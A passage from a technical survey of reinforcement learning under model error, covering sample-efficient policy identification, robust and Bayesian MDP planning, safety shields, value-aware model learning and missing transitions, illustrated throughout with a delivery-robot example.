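The agent that tested sensitive pairs could try any action in any state, while the Q-learning agent had to reach a state before trying actions there. Epshteyn and colleagues give this as the reason why Q-learning rarely caught up. They partly made up for it by telling the Q-learning agent the exact transition probabilities of every action it tried, but the comparison still mixes the benefit of choosing the right pairs with the benefit of not having to travel. The comparison with random order doesn't have this problem, because both of those agents could sample anywhere.

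Badings and colleagues make the same assumption. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (Taupin, Jedra and Proutière, 2022) distinguishes a generative model, which lets the learner sample any state-action pair, from a forward model, in which the learner follows the process and chooses only its actions. Most real agents have to learn under a forward model. To observe 100 delivery attempts at the gate after crossing the bridge, the robot has to try the crossing about 111 times and will end up in the ditch about 11 times.

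Engineers can sample anywhere in a simulator, but the samples come from its own probabilities, so they can't be used to find where those probabilities are wrong. The assumption that data can be gathered anywhere is more reasonable for some of the regions described earlier. If all the sand in an area has the same slipping probability, an engineer can measure it on a patch near the workshop, without sending the vehicle to the distant sand on its route.

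### How much data it takes to identify the best policy

Al Marjani and Proutiere study the minimum number of samples a learner needs to find the optimal policy with an error probability of at most δ, when it may sample any state-action pair. They start from the set of alternative models, in which the policy that is optimal in the true model isn't optimal. If one of these alternatives would produce nearly the same data as the true model, the learner can't yet be sure which policy is best.

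The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different the data would look. For one state-action pair, it is the average logarithm of how many times more likely an observation is in the true world than in the alternative. A divergence of zero means that samples of this pair can't tell the two apart. For every alternative model, any learner that meets the error limit needs

Σ n(s, a) · KL(s, a) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ)

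Here n(s, a) is the expected number of samples of the pair (s, a), KL(s, a) is the pair's divergence, and the right-hand side is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities δ and 1 − δ. The right-hand side is 2.65 when δ = 0.05. The learner should distribute its samples so that it needs as few as possible to rule out the hardest alternative.

In the delivery example, suppose that only p is uncertain. The nearest alternative has p = 0.870, where the road becomes as good as the bridge. The divergence between 0.9 and 0.870 is 0.0044 per crossing, so the learner needs at least 2.65/0.0044, or about 600 crossings. The robot's record has only 20. If only q is uncertain, the learner needs about 240 attempts on the road.

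If both probabilities are uncertain, the minimum rises to about 1,650 samples, with 61% of them on the bridge. The hardest alternative is p = 0.882 and q = 0.428, where both routes are worth 63.5. Each probability changes less than it would have to if it changed alone, so both changes are harder to detect.

The hardest alternative in a larger model has the same form. In any alternative, some one-step deviation, which takes an action a in a state s, is better than the nominal policy. The comparison between the two depends only on the rows the policy uses and the row for s and a. Changing any other row would make the alternative easier to detect without improving the deviation. So the hardest alternative changes only the rows the nominal policy uses and the row for one suboptimal action, by just enough to make the deviation as good as the policy.

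The transition probabilities for the actions a policy uses can affect its comparison with every alternative action, while those for an unused action affect only the comparison with that action. An unused action therefore needs many samples only if it is nearly as good as the best action in its state, or if its outcomes vary a lot in value.

Computing the ideal distribution of samples exactly is very hard because the set of alternatives can be non-convex. Al Marjani and Proutiere use an approximation with an explicit formula. Roughly, the number of samples for a state-action pair that the policy doesn't use is proportional to the variance of the next state's value divided by the square of the action's gap, so halving the gap quadruples the samples. The pairs that the policy uses all get equal shares, even in states that the agent would hardly ever reach.

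Their algorithm recomputes these shares after each sample and samples the pair that is furthest behind its share. It also gives every pair a small minimum number of samples, in case bad early estimates made an important pair look unimportant. They compared it with BESPOKE, an earlier adaptive algorithm, on two random models, one with two states and two actions and the other with five states and ten actions. Their algorithm needed far fewer samples on both. However, BESPOKE was easy to beat because it uses more than 99% of its samples in a fixed initial phase, before it starts adapting.

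The new algorithm's sample count matched the theoretical limit only when the allowed error probability was as low as 10⁻¹⁴. At ordinary error levels, it needed more samples than the limit. Worst-case theory is even less useful for deciding where to sample, because sampling all state-action pairs equally already matches its bounds.

Finding the exact best policy may not be worth so much data. The 1,650 samples in the delivery example are needed to rule out the possibility that the two routes are equally good, in which case either choice would be fine. Taupin and colleagues let the learner stop once it has a policy within some ε of the best. In their bound, the number of samples is inversely proportional to the square of the sum of ε and the smallest gap, so accepting a slightly worse policy greatly reduces that number when the gap is tiny.

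Taupin and colleagues also study models where d known features describe each pair and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. A sample of one pair then provides information about others with similar features, so the bound grows with d instead of the number of pairs. Their learner can compute its sampling plan before seeing any data, because the plan depends only on the features. Since the plan doesn't use the rewards, it doesn't account for some errors mattering more than others for the task.

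### Exploring from the start state

If the agent has to travel to the states it wants to sample, the visit counts n(s, a) must be ones that some exploration policy can produce. If the agent reaches a state only once in a thousand episodes, each visit takes a thousand episodes on average. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) studies this case for problems with a fixed number of steps per episode, after which the agent returns to the start.

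The PIPS algorithm finds the best policy in the model estimated so far. It then draws random models from a probability distribution that reflects the data until it finds one in which that policy isn't optimal. This model is called the challenger. PIPS rewards an exploration policy for visiting the state-action pairs where the estimated model and the challenger differ most, runs it for one episode, and updates the estimates. In a shrinking share of episodes, it heads for a randomly chosen pair instead, so that it doesn't overlook any part of the model.

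The search for a challenger accounts for both sensitivity and uncertainty without computing either. Rows with little data vary a lot between the random models, while well-measured rows barely change. A draw counts only if it changes the optimal policy, so an error like the one in m can never produce a challenger on its own. PIPS can also find errors in several rows that change the policy only together, which a ranking of single rows misses.

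Kone and Jamieson prove that, if only one policy is optimal, the estimated probability of having the wrong policy falls exponentially in the long run with the number of episodes, at the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve. They give no useful guarantee for a moderate number of episodes, which a designer with a limited budget would need. PIPS also has to draw one or more complete random models in every episode, which is slow when there are many states.

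The experiments compared PIPS with three other exploration algorithms on three small problems. The largest improvement came on the problem where the best first action rarely leads to the other states, while several bad first actions each lead to one of them with certainty. To learn how to act in those states, the agent has to choose bad actions on purpose. Algorithms that try to maximize reward while they learn rarely do this. The experiments had no stopping rule, so they don't show how well PIPS can detect when it has enough data.

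### Weighting errors by their cost in continuous control

With finitely many policies, small errors in the model usually don't change which one is optimal. But if a controller sets a continuous quantity, such as the force on a rudder, almost any error changes the optimal setting slightly. The stability radius is then practically zero, so it is no longer useful for ranking errors.

Small errors in the model still add little cost, because the best controller is at the bottom of a smooth cost curve, where the slope is zero. The extra cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the error. The importance of each error depends on how strongly it shifts the controller and how quickly the cost rises with that shift.

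Suppose the state x changes to ax + bu when the controller applies the input u, and the aim is to bring it to zero in one step. The best input is u = −(a/b)x, which depends only on the ratio of a to b. Let the true values be a = 1 and b = 0.5. If both estimates are 10% too high, the controller still brings the state to zero. If only the estimate of a is 10% too high, the controller overshoots by 0.1x. For small errors, the squared distance from zero after the step is roughly (error in a − 2 × error in b)²x². An experiment that applies u = −2x measures a − 2b, the combination whose error determines this distance.

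*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) develops this idea for linear systems with many variables and random noise. The learner chooses inputs for a fixed number of steps, within a limit on their average energy, and then proposes a controller. The measure of success is this controller's cost in the true system, compared with that of the best controller. The main application is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem whose cost is quadratic in the state and the input.

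Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm, TOPLE, picks inputs that reduce the errors with the greatest effect on this cost. How much each error matters depends on the true system, which the learner doesn't know, so TOPLE estimates the system, designs new inputs for that estimate, collects data, and repeats. They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with finite data. They also construct problems where learning every parameter equally well is worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

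They show that once the learner has gathered the data, it should simply use the controller that is optimal for the estimated system. Trusting an estimated model can be dangerous, but their assumptions exclude the worst dangers. The cost and the best controller must change smoothly with the parameters near the true system, so a small error cannot suddenly cause a large loss.

### What knowing a probability is worth

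In the delivery example, we can measure the benefit of data in rewards. The value of perfect information is how much more the robot would expect to earn per delivery if it learned the true probability p before choosing a route. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0, with all values equally likely. Without more data, the robot takes the bridge and expects to earn 64.8. If it knew p, it would take the road whenever p was below 0.870, which happens 35% of the time. In those cases it would gain 2.5 on average, so knowing p is worth 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.87 per delivery.

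For q between 0.3 and 0.5, the road is better only when q is above 0.474. This happens 13% of the time, and the average gain in those cases is 0.33, so knowing q is worth 0.04. Knowing m is worth nothing because it never changes the route. The table also shows two other ranges, each with the same average as before.

| Probability | Possible range | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| p (bridge holds) | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.87 |
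| p | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0 |
| q (road gets through) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| q | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.45 |
| m (delivery works) | any | 0 |

If the robot already knows that p is between 0.88 and 0.92 but knows little about q, it should measure q first. Ranking by stability radius would still put p first, because the radii have not changed.

Information about several probabilities can be worth more together than separately. With p between 0.8 and 1.0 and q between 0.3 and 0.5, knowing both is worth 0.94, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 0.87 and 0.04. The difference can be much larger when two errors change the policy only in combination, because each measurement may then be worthless without the other.

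Real measurements are also worth less than perfect information. With p between 0.8 and 1.0, a single test crossing fails one time in ten. If it fails, the average estimate of p drops to 0.867 and the robot gains about 0.2 by switching to the road, so the test is worth only 0.02. Ten test crossings are worth 0.22, about a quarter of the value of perfect information, and the robot should switch if two or more fail.

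These values are per delivery, so a robot that makes many deliveries can justify more tests. Every delivery over the bridge also tests p, but provides no information about q. The robot has to take the road to learn about q, and trying it once before switching to the bridge loses 1.0 on average. Even if a single attempt revealed q exactly, a robot with q between 0.3 and 0.5 would need about 23 deliveries to make up this loss.

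### When the measurement itself is dangerous

Most of these methods count samples and treat them all as equally expensive. Wagenmaker and colleagues limit the energy of the inputs, but they judge the learner only by its final controller, not by what happens while it learns. In PIPS, the agent returns safely to the start after every episode, but a real robot could be wrecked during an episode and be unable to return.

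On average, ten test crossings put the delivery robot in the ditch once. If getting it out costs 50, the 0.22 gained per delivery makes up for this after about 230 deliveries. If the fall destroys the robot, at a loss of 1,000, this takes about 4,600 deliveries. A failed attempt on the road only loses time. Ranking measurements by value per unit of expected cost, including damage, can therefore give a different order from ranking them by value per sample.

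In 2005, Abbeel and Ng reported that a helicopter had crashed because it explored too aggressively. Epshteyn and colleagues mention this case. Their method is meant to reduce such risks by testing fewer things, but it doesn't distinguish safe tests from dangerous ones. It would give low flight a high priority for testing if a modest change in the crash probability could make flying low the best plan. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 low flights without a crash. If the chance is really one in a hundred, the helicopter will probably crash within the first 70.

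Exploring only with actions that look safe, or using a shield that blocks risky ones, prevents some of these losses, but it also keeps the agent from collecting the data that would show whether the avoided actions are actually risky. Similarly, an algorithm that keeps losses low while learning sometimes needs more data than necessary to identify the best policy. Kone and Jamieson cite a proof of this, and Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a similar result for linear control.

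Sometimes the designer can avoid the conflict by measuring the cause in another way. An engineer can load-test the bridge with sandbags before any robot crosses it, or send a cheap robot without a parcel. These tests differ slightly from a real crossing, so the planner should allow for some error in p even after many successful tests.

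## Using the ranking when no more data can be had

Sometimes an agent has to act before anyone can collect more data. The planner can prepare for the worst errors consistent with the existing data, and the ranking shows which rows need carefully chosen error limits. If the planner uses a learned model, its designers can also refit it to the same data so that it is most accurate where errors do the most harm.

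### Planning for the worst case

An uncertainty set contains all the transition probabilities that the planner regards as possible. If U(s, a) is the set of possible rows for action a in state s, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For each action, the planner finds the possible row with the worst expected result, then chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks the row after seeing the action.

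The planner can solve the equation by repeated substitution, just as it would the ordinary one. As *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, each round still shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. The only extra work is finding the minimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui use sets of rows under which the recorded data are not too unlikely, which reduces this work to a search over a single number.

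In the delivery example, suppose that m is known and q lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

| Range of p | Bridge, worst case | Always road, worst case | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 61.2 | 60.7 | bridge |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 57.6 | 60.7 | road |

With the narrower range, the bridge remains the robust choice even though p could be 0.05 too high, which is more than its stability radius of 0.030. The radius assumes that q is exactly 0.4. If it were, the road would be worth 62.6 and would be the robust choice. But q is also uncertain, which lowers the road's worst case and favours the bridge.

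With the wider range, the robot switches to the road. If the nominal model was right after all, the switch costs 2.2 per delivery.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the designer's goal. If p is between 0.8 and 1.0, a robot that takes the bridge can lose at most 6.6 compared with the best route, which happens when p is 0.8 and q is 0.45. A robot that takes the road can lose 11.3, when p is 1.0 and q is 0.35. The bridge is better for a designer who wants to limit regret, and the road is better for one who wants the highest guaranteed value.

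### Why independent rows make planning easier but too cautious

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst possible row of transition probabilities for each state and action, on the assumption that each row can vary independently of the others. This assumption, called (s, a)-rectangularity, makes the problem solvable because the worst rows always combine into one possible model, so the planner can find them one at a time.

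A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps states independent but lets the rows for different actions in the same state depend on each other. A small model in Grand-Clément's notes shows the difference. From the start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start state.

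Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 1. If the two rows can vary separately, both actions may always lead to the bad state, so no policy guarantees any reward. If the rows must share the same p, an agent that picks each action with equal probability reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. At γ = 0.9 this guarantees a value of 2.4, while always taking the same action still guarantees nothing. The best robust policy may therefore have to randomize, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP or under (s, a)-rectangularity.

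Links between different states are harder to handle. The worst row in one state may require a value of the shared cause that is harmless in another, so the planner can't find each state's worst row separately. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that with no restrictions on the set, even approximating the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that without rectangularity, no Bellman update shrinks the error in every round. Yet such links are common. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that they arise whenever rows share a parameter, or when a statistician estimates one confidence region for the whole model.

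Ignoring the links between probabilities can make a planner far too cautious. Suppose an east wind makes the bridge harder to cross but holds the gate open, and a west wind does the reverse. The wind changes p and m by equal amounts in opposite directions, up to 0.1. A rectangular set allows p = 0.8 and m = 0.7 together, which would reduce the bridge's value to 50.4, but no wind can lower both. The true worst case is p = 1.0 and m = 0.7, where the bridge is worth 63.0.

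The difference also changes the decision. With q known to be 0.4, always taking the road is worth 54.8 in its worst case, so the road is the better choice under the rectangular set, but the bridge is better under the true set. Here the planner can avoid the problem by trying every wind strength for both routes. This is practical for a region with one shared cause and a few candidate policies, but not for hundreds of causes.

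Nilim and El Ghaoui's sets are an example of how the caution builds up with the number of rows. Nilim and El Ghaoui start with all the transition matrices whose log-likelihood on the recorded data falls below the best-fitting matrix's by no more than a fixed allowance. The rows share this allowance. To make the rows independent, Nilim and El Ghaoui work out how far each row could move if it used the whole allowance alone, and then let all the rows move that far at once. With 100 rows, the worst case can use 100 times the original allowance.

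Nilim and El Ghaoui's method allows the rows to change at every step, even when the true ones are fixed. They also show that, in an endless process with discounting, this doesn't make the guaranteed value more cautious, because keeping the same rows at every step can already produce the worst case.

### Rows that share factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a way to link rows while keeping the problem solvable. They write every row as a mixture of a small number r of distributions over next states, which they call factors:

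P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u_i(s, a) w_i(s′)

The sum runs over the factors. The weights u_i(s, a) are known and add up to 1, while the factors w_i are uncertain. A change in one factor affects every row that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement assume that each factor can vary independently of the others, which they call r-rectangularity. They prove that some optimal robust policy then takes one fixed action in each state, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. In two numerical examples, their policy had a better worst case than the policy from an s-rectangular set and earned more under the nominal model.

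However, linking the rows in this way doesn't by itself make the plan less cautious. In their model, the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state. The worst choice for a factor therefore puts the most weight on next states with low values, and it is the same for every row that uses the factor. Choosing the factors separately for each row would lead to the same worst case, and so the same guaranteed value. The improvement in the examples must come from the range of rows that the factors allow. Estimating a few factors from all the data can still be a good way to narrow that range.

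The wind in the delivery example doesn't fit this pattern, because it helps in one state and hurts in another. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines factors for some states with independent rows for the rest. This covers more models but still requires the factors to vary independently.

### Limiting how many rows may be wrong

Another way to make the policy less cautious is to plan for only a few large errors. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, allow at most D states to differ from the nominal model, and let the probabilities in those states lie anywhere in their uncertainty sets. If D is zero, this is ordinary planning, and if D equals the number of states, it is the usual worst case.

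They also give a formula for choosing D. Suppose a model has 1,000 states and each is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. With 99% probability, at most 21 of them are wrong, so a policy that can withstand 21 errors is very likely to be safe. The formula doesn't apply if the errors share a cause.

The table applies the idea to the delivery example, with p between 0.8 and 1.0, q between 0.35 and 0.45, and m between 0.7 and 0.9. For each route, it uses the p, q and m within these ranges that give the route its lowest value.

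| Rows that may be wrong | Errors against the bridge | Bridge | Errors against the road | Always road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | 56.7 | m | 54.8 |
| 2 | p and m | 50.4 | q and m | 53.1 |

The bridge is better if only one row may be wrong, but the road is better if two may be. Allowing a third error changes nothing because neither route uses all three rows.

The rows that nature picks also form a ranking, which takes into account how wrong each estimate could be. If m were certain to lie between 0.75 and 0.85, nature would change p first to make the bridge worse. But this ranks probabilities by their effect on value, so it can still put m first even though m affects both routes. Listing the errors that nature picks against each route separately solves this problem. The error in m appears in both lists, while p appears only in the bridge's list and q only in the road's, so p and q are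 the probabilities that separate the two routes.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard if nature must choose all the wrong states at the start, even when each state's uncertainty set is just a line segment. Mannor and colleagues show that the problem becomes much easier if nature can choose as the process unfolds and the agent can see when a deviation occurs, as a helicopter pilot notices a storm. In this version, D limits the number of steps at which the probabilities may deviate, not the number of states. The planner includes the number of remaining deviations, d, in the state and works backwards from the last step. At each step, nature either leaves the nominal row in place and keeps its d deviations, or imposes the worst row and has d − 1 left.

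In the delivery example with one deviation, nature does the most harm by keeping p unchanged at the bridge and lowering m later at the gate. This leaves the robot with 56.7, whereas lowering p would leave it with 57.6.

### Blocking actions that may be too risky

Worst-case planning can also apply to safety alone, leaving the agent free to pursue reward by any method. A shield is a program that restricts the actions a learning agent may take. Earlier shields for MDPs mostly needed to know the probabilities relevant to safety. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built one that needs only samples, in three steps:

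1. Use the samples to calculate a confidence interval for every probability relevant to safety.
2. For every state, calculate an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe event when the agent acts as safely as possible and the true probabilities are the worst in their intervals.
3. While the agent acts, keep track of how much risk it is still allowed to take, and block any choice whose worst-case risk exceeds this budget.

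Suppose the delivery robot's probability of ending up in the ditch must be at most 0.15. Two of its 20 recorded crossings failed. A shield that relied on the estimated failure probability of 0.1 would allow the bridge. But the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.01 to 0.32, so the robust shield only lets the robot choose the bridge at random with a probability of up to 0.47, and otherwise keeps it on the road. This meets the limit because 0.47 × 0.32 is about 0.15. With 2,000 crossings and the same failure rate, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.11, and the robot could always use the bridge. The probabilities q and m don't affect this risk, so the shield doesn't need data on them.

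Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows is safe. They also prove that a shield calculated exactly allows every policy that is safe for all models in the set.

They tested the shield on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of the game Pac-Man, with two variants of each and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. For comparison, they gave an older shield the estimated probabilities without intervals. With small and moderate samples, the older shield earned high rewards but often failed to meet the required level of safety. The robust shield met the requirement but earned less when data was scarce. As the samples grew, its results approached those of a shield given the true probabilities.

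Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used only 15 episodes for each safety measurement and averaged the results over three runs. That is too few to check a small failure probability precisely, so confidence in the shield rests more on the proof than on the measurements. The shield also needs enough data to work. In a slippery variant of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no policy could guarantee the required safety. The designer can then accept more risk, get more data or not deploy the agent.

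### Worst cases in a learned world model

A learned world model has no table of transition probabilities, so a planner can't calculate an interval for each row. Many such models convert camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. Small changes to these numbers may not correspond to anything that can happen in the real world, so an unrestricted search for the worst case can find impossible disasters.

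*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) restricts the search in two ways. The altered prediction has to stay within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original, and a separate detector penalizes latent states unlike those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits using held-out recordings, so that new recordings of the same kind should stay within them with a chosen probability, such as 99%. They then train a disturbance to make the predictions as bad as these limits allow, along with a policy to stay safe despite it.

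The size of the set strongly affects how many states the method misclassifies. In a simulation, a car had to avoid an obstacle while random disturbances shifted its position. With the calibrated limits, the method marked 2% of the safe states as unsafe and missed 7% of the unsafe ones. Doubling the allowed divergence raised the share of safe states marked as unsafe to 73%, and halving it raised the share of unsafe states missed to 27%.

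Next they simulated a robot arm that had to tip one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied, and the robot couldn't observe them. A filter took over whenever it predicted that the robot's planned action was unsafe. The table shows the results of 2,000 attempts with one of the policies they tested. The remaining attempts ran out of time.

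| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% |
| Worst of several sampled predictions | 46% | 50% |
| Worst case without the detector | 0% | 43% |
| Worst case with the detector | 73% | 19% |

Without the detector, the filter predicted failure so often that the robot never completed the task. Sampling a few predictions and preparing for the worst of them helped very little, probably because a small sample rarely includes the worst plausible outcome.

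The method also helped when Seo and Bajcsy trained and tested it with fixed physical properties, so that the uncertainty came only from the model and the limited camera view. The same type of policy then succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a filter that used the average prediction. This result is more relevant to an agent whose model is wrong but whose environment doesn't change.

On a real robot arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. In another test, the robot sampled eight possible actions and chose the one with the best worst-case prediction. This raised its success rate from 35% to 70%, though with only 20 attempts per method.

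Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the search can't find outcomes the world model never learned to represent. The calibration also applies only to situations like those in the recordings, and a search for bad outcomes tends to move away from those situations.

### Weighing the possible models by probability

Worst-case planning treats every model in the set alike, however unlikely it is. A Bayesian planner instead gives each model a probability based on the data and a prior belief. It can then control its caution by averaging a policy's results over only the worst share of the models. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk.

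Suppose again that p is between 0.8 and 1.0 and q between 0.35 and 0.45, with all values equally likely.

| Models included in the average | Bridge | Always road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 64.8 | 62.6 | bridge |
| worst half | 61.2 | 61.7 | road |
| only the worst | 57.6 | 60.7 | road |

The chosen policy changes when the average covers about the worst 60% of the models. The designer still has to choose the share, but can see how much caution would change the policy.

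The calculation for the road applies the average separately at each step. Han, He and Liu (2025) do the same in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, using one risk measure for uncertainty about the transition probabilities and another for the randomness of individual outcomes. Even a robot that knows p exactly may want to avoid a route with a 10% chance of ending in the ditch, and more data would not change that preference.

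They illustrate the distinction with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the true income distribution. Combining both uncertainties in one risk measure gives the average of the worst 5% of incomes across all distributions the policymaker considers possible. Keeping them separate lets the policymaker calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution and prepare for the worst half of these results.

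Han and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for this approach and an algorithm that alternates between updating the probabilities of the models and planning. They prove that the algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy for its training environment. As data accumulates, probability concentrates on models that match that environment's transition rows, and the extra caution about those rows fades. This is appropriate if the agent will act in the same environment, but it leaves little protection if the training environment is a simulator with the wrong transition probabilities.

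### Fitting a model to the decisions that depend on it

Designers usually fit a learned model by making the observed next states as likely as possible. This treats two errors alike if they are equally improbable, even if one costs much more than the other. Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, fits the model to the values of the next states instead. For a model P̂ and a value function V, the loss is

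Σ ( Σ [ P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′) )²

The outer sum runs over the recorded state-action pairs and the inner sum over the next states. The true row P is unknown, so in practice the value of the observed next state replaces the expected value under P. Apart from the discount factor, the expression inside the square is the one-step error from the exact formula for value differences. Training the model on this loss therefore accounts for sensitivity.

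Suppose a small model has to use the same slipping probability for an icy ledge and a gravel path. The true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, and there is equal data on both. A slip lowers the value by 72 on the ledge but by only 10 on the gravel. An ordinary fit gives a probability of 0.25, which is wrong for both. The value-aware fit gives 0.106, which is nearly right for the ledge. The value function V depends on the model and so isn't known in advance. The planner therefore either fits the model to a class of value functions or alternates between fitting the model and updating V.

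Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2020. Two models are value equivalent if one Bellman update gives the same result in both for every policy and value function in chosen sets. Rawat explains that a small model can meet this condition for a limited set of policies and functions even if it would be useless as a simulator. A later version, proper value equivalence, requires only that each policy have the same value in both models.

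A value-equivalent model can be very inaccurate about what happens next. In the delivery example, suppose the model predicts that the bridge leads to the gate with probability 0.495, back to the start with probability 0.5 and to the ditch with probability 0.005. The total variation distance from the true row is 0.5, but the bridge policy is still worth

0.9 × (0.495 × 80 + 0.5 × 64.8) = 64.8

The value-aware loss is zero, and the planner correctly chooses the bridge.

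The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2020. It trains its model to predict rewards, values and the moves its search selects. The loss does not require the model to predict the next state.

When the model samples random next states, an incorrect value function can minimize this kind of loss. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves this for MuZero's loss, even when the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. This happens because the sampled next state and the observed one can differ by chance. On the bridge, one is the gate and the other the ditch 18% of the time, so the correct values of 80 and 0 have an average squared error of 1,152. Giving both states a value of 72 halves the error to 576, but no longer distinguishes the gate from the ditch.

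### When the reward or the policy changes

A value-aware model can mislead a planner once the task changes. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot sets a penalty of 100 for landing in the ditch. In the true world, the bridge is then worth 54.8 and the robot should take the road. The value-equivalent model above gives the ditch a probability of only 0.005, which puts the bridge's value at 63.9, so a planner using it still chooses the bridge. The robot loses 7.8 per delivery compared with taking the road. A shield based on this model would also underestimate the danger of each crossing by a factor of 20.

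A change of policy can also cause errors. A robot that picks between the two routes with equal probability earns 64.1 in the true world but 63.8 in the model. This error is small, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that MuZero's model may be much less reliable for policies very different from the one that trained it. It cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues on what MuZero learns. Planning compares the current policy with others, so an unreliable model could prevent the planner from finding a better one.

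One reply is to train the model on everything that might matter later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this for controlling communication networks, where the model should predict service quality, energy use and safety-related outcomes even if it can't simulate the whole network. In the delivery example, requiring the model to predict the probability of the ditch as well as the value would rule out the false row. Because there are three possible next states, these two requirements determine the row exactly. A row with many possible next states needs many more requirements, and a small model may not be able to meet them all.

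The designer can also refit the model whenever the reward changes, which requires keeping the original recordings. Refitting works less well when the policy changes, because the recordings may contain little data on the states the new policy visits. Until there is more data, the designer can limit the planner to policies close to those in the recordings, though it may then miss a much better policy.

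An ordinary fit doesn't completely avoid the problem either. If the model is too small to represent everything, it will be most accurate about whatever is common in the data, which may not include the ditch. An ordinary fit is safer when nobody knows the model's future tasks, while a value-aware fit makes better use of a small model whose task will stay the same.

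## What sensitivity analysis can and cannot say about acting safely

Much of a model can be wrong without changing what an agent should do. The delivery robot picks the right route whatever m is, and if q is correct, it only needs to know that p is above 0.870. This suggests that, to act safely, an agent needs to know only the parts of the world its choice depends on, and that anyone checking the agent can concentrate on those parts.

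Work on AI systems contains similar ideas. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model may represent only the components of the world that are useful for prediction and decisions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, doesn't require a complete model either. The detail needed depends on the safety requirement and on where people use the system.

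The argument works only if the analysis finds the right parts of the model. The analysis can miss outcomes that the model leaves out, comparisons between policies other than the best one, and harm that isn't included in the reward.

### Transitions the model leaves out

A small change to the delivery example shows what can go wrong. Getting the robot out of the ditch now costs the owner 1,000, paid on the step after the fall. The robot can also stay at home, which is worth 0. Taking the bridge is then worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000) = −25.2, while always taking the road is still worth 62.6, so the road is best.

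The road's value is positive for every positive q, so no error in q can make staying at home better than taking the road. The bridge's value doesn't depend on q. The road's row therefore has an infinite stability radius, and a ranking by policy sensitivity would put q last.

But perhaps the road runs along the same ditch. Let x be the chance that an attempt ends there, which the nominal model sets to zero, and take x from the chance of returning to the start. The road's value R then satisfies

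R = 0.9 × (0.4 × 80 − 1,000x + (0.6 − x) R)

| Chance of the ditch per attempt | Value of always taking the road |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 |
| 1% | 42.2 |
| 3.2% | 0 |
| 5% | −32.1 |

At 3.2%, the expected cost of a fall cancels the expected gain from reaching the gate. Above that, the robot should stay at home.

The omission also hides the importance of q, which ranked last only because the model had no ditch beside the road. Staying at home is better whenever x is more than 0.08q, so if x is 2%, the road is worth taking only when q is above 0.25.

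Most of the methods described so far would miss this, because they change only the probabilities of outcomes that the nominal model already allows. The choice of distance also matters, because a limit on total variation distance lets probability move to a new outcome if the planner lists it as a successor, while a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the perturbed row from the nominal one does not. That divergence is infinite whenever the perturbed row allows an outcome that the nominal row rules out.

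Data can put an upper bound on the probability of an outcome missing from the model, but this takes many observations. If each attempt on the road had a 3.2% chance of a fall, 20 attempts would pass without one about half the time. It takes 93 attempts without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 3.2%.

A designer who can't list every possible accident can add a single outcome called "anything else" and give it a loss L. In this example, the road stays worthwhile as long as the probability of that outcome is below 32/L, which is 3.2% for a loss of 1,000 and 0.032% for a loss of 100,000. The calculation gives a limit on the combined probability of all the unlisted accidents, but it doesn't identify them.

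### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

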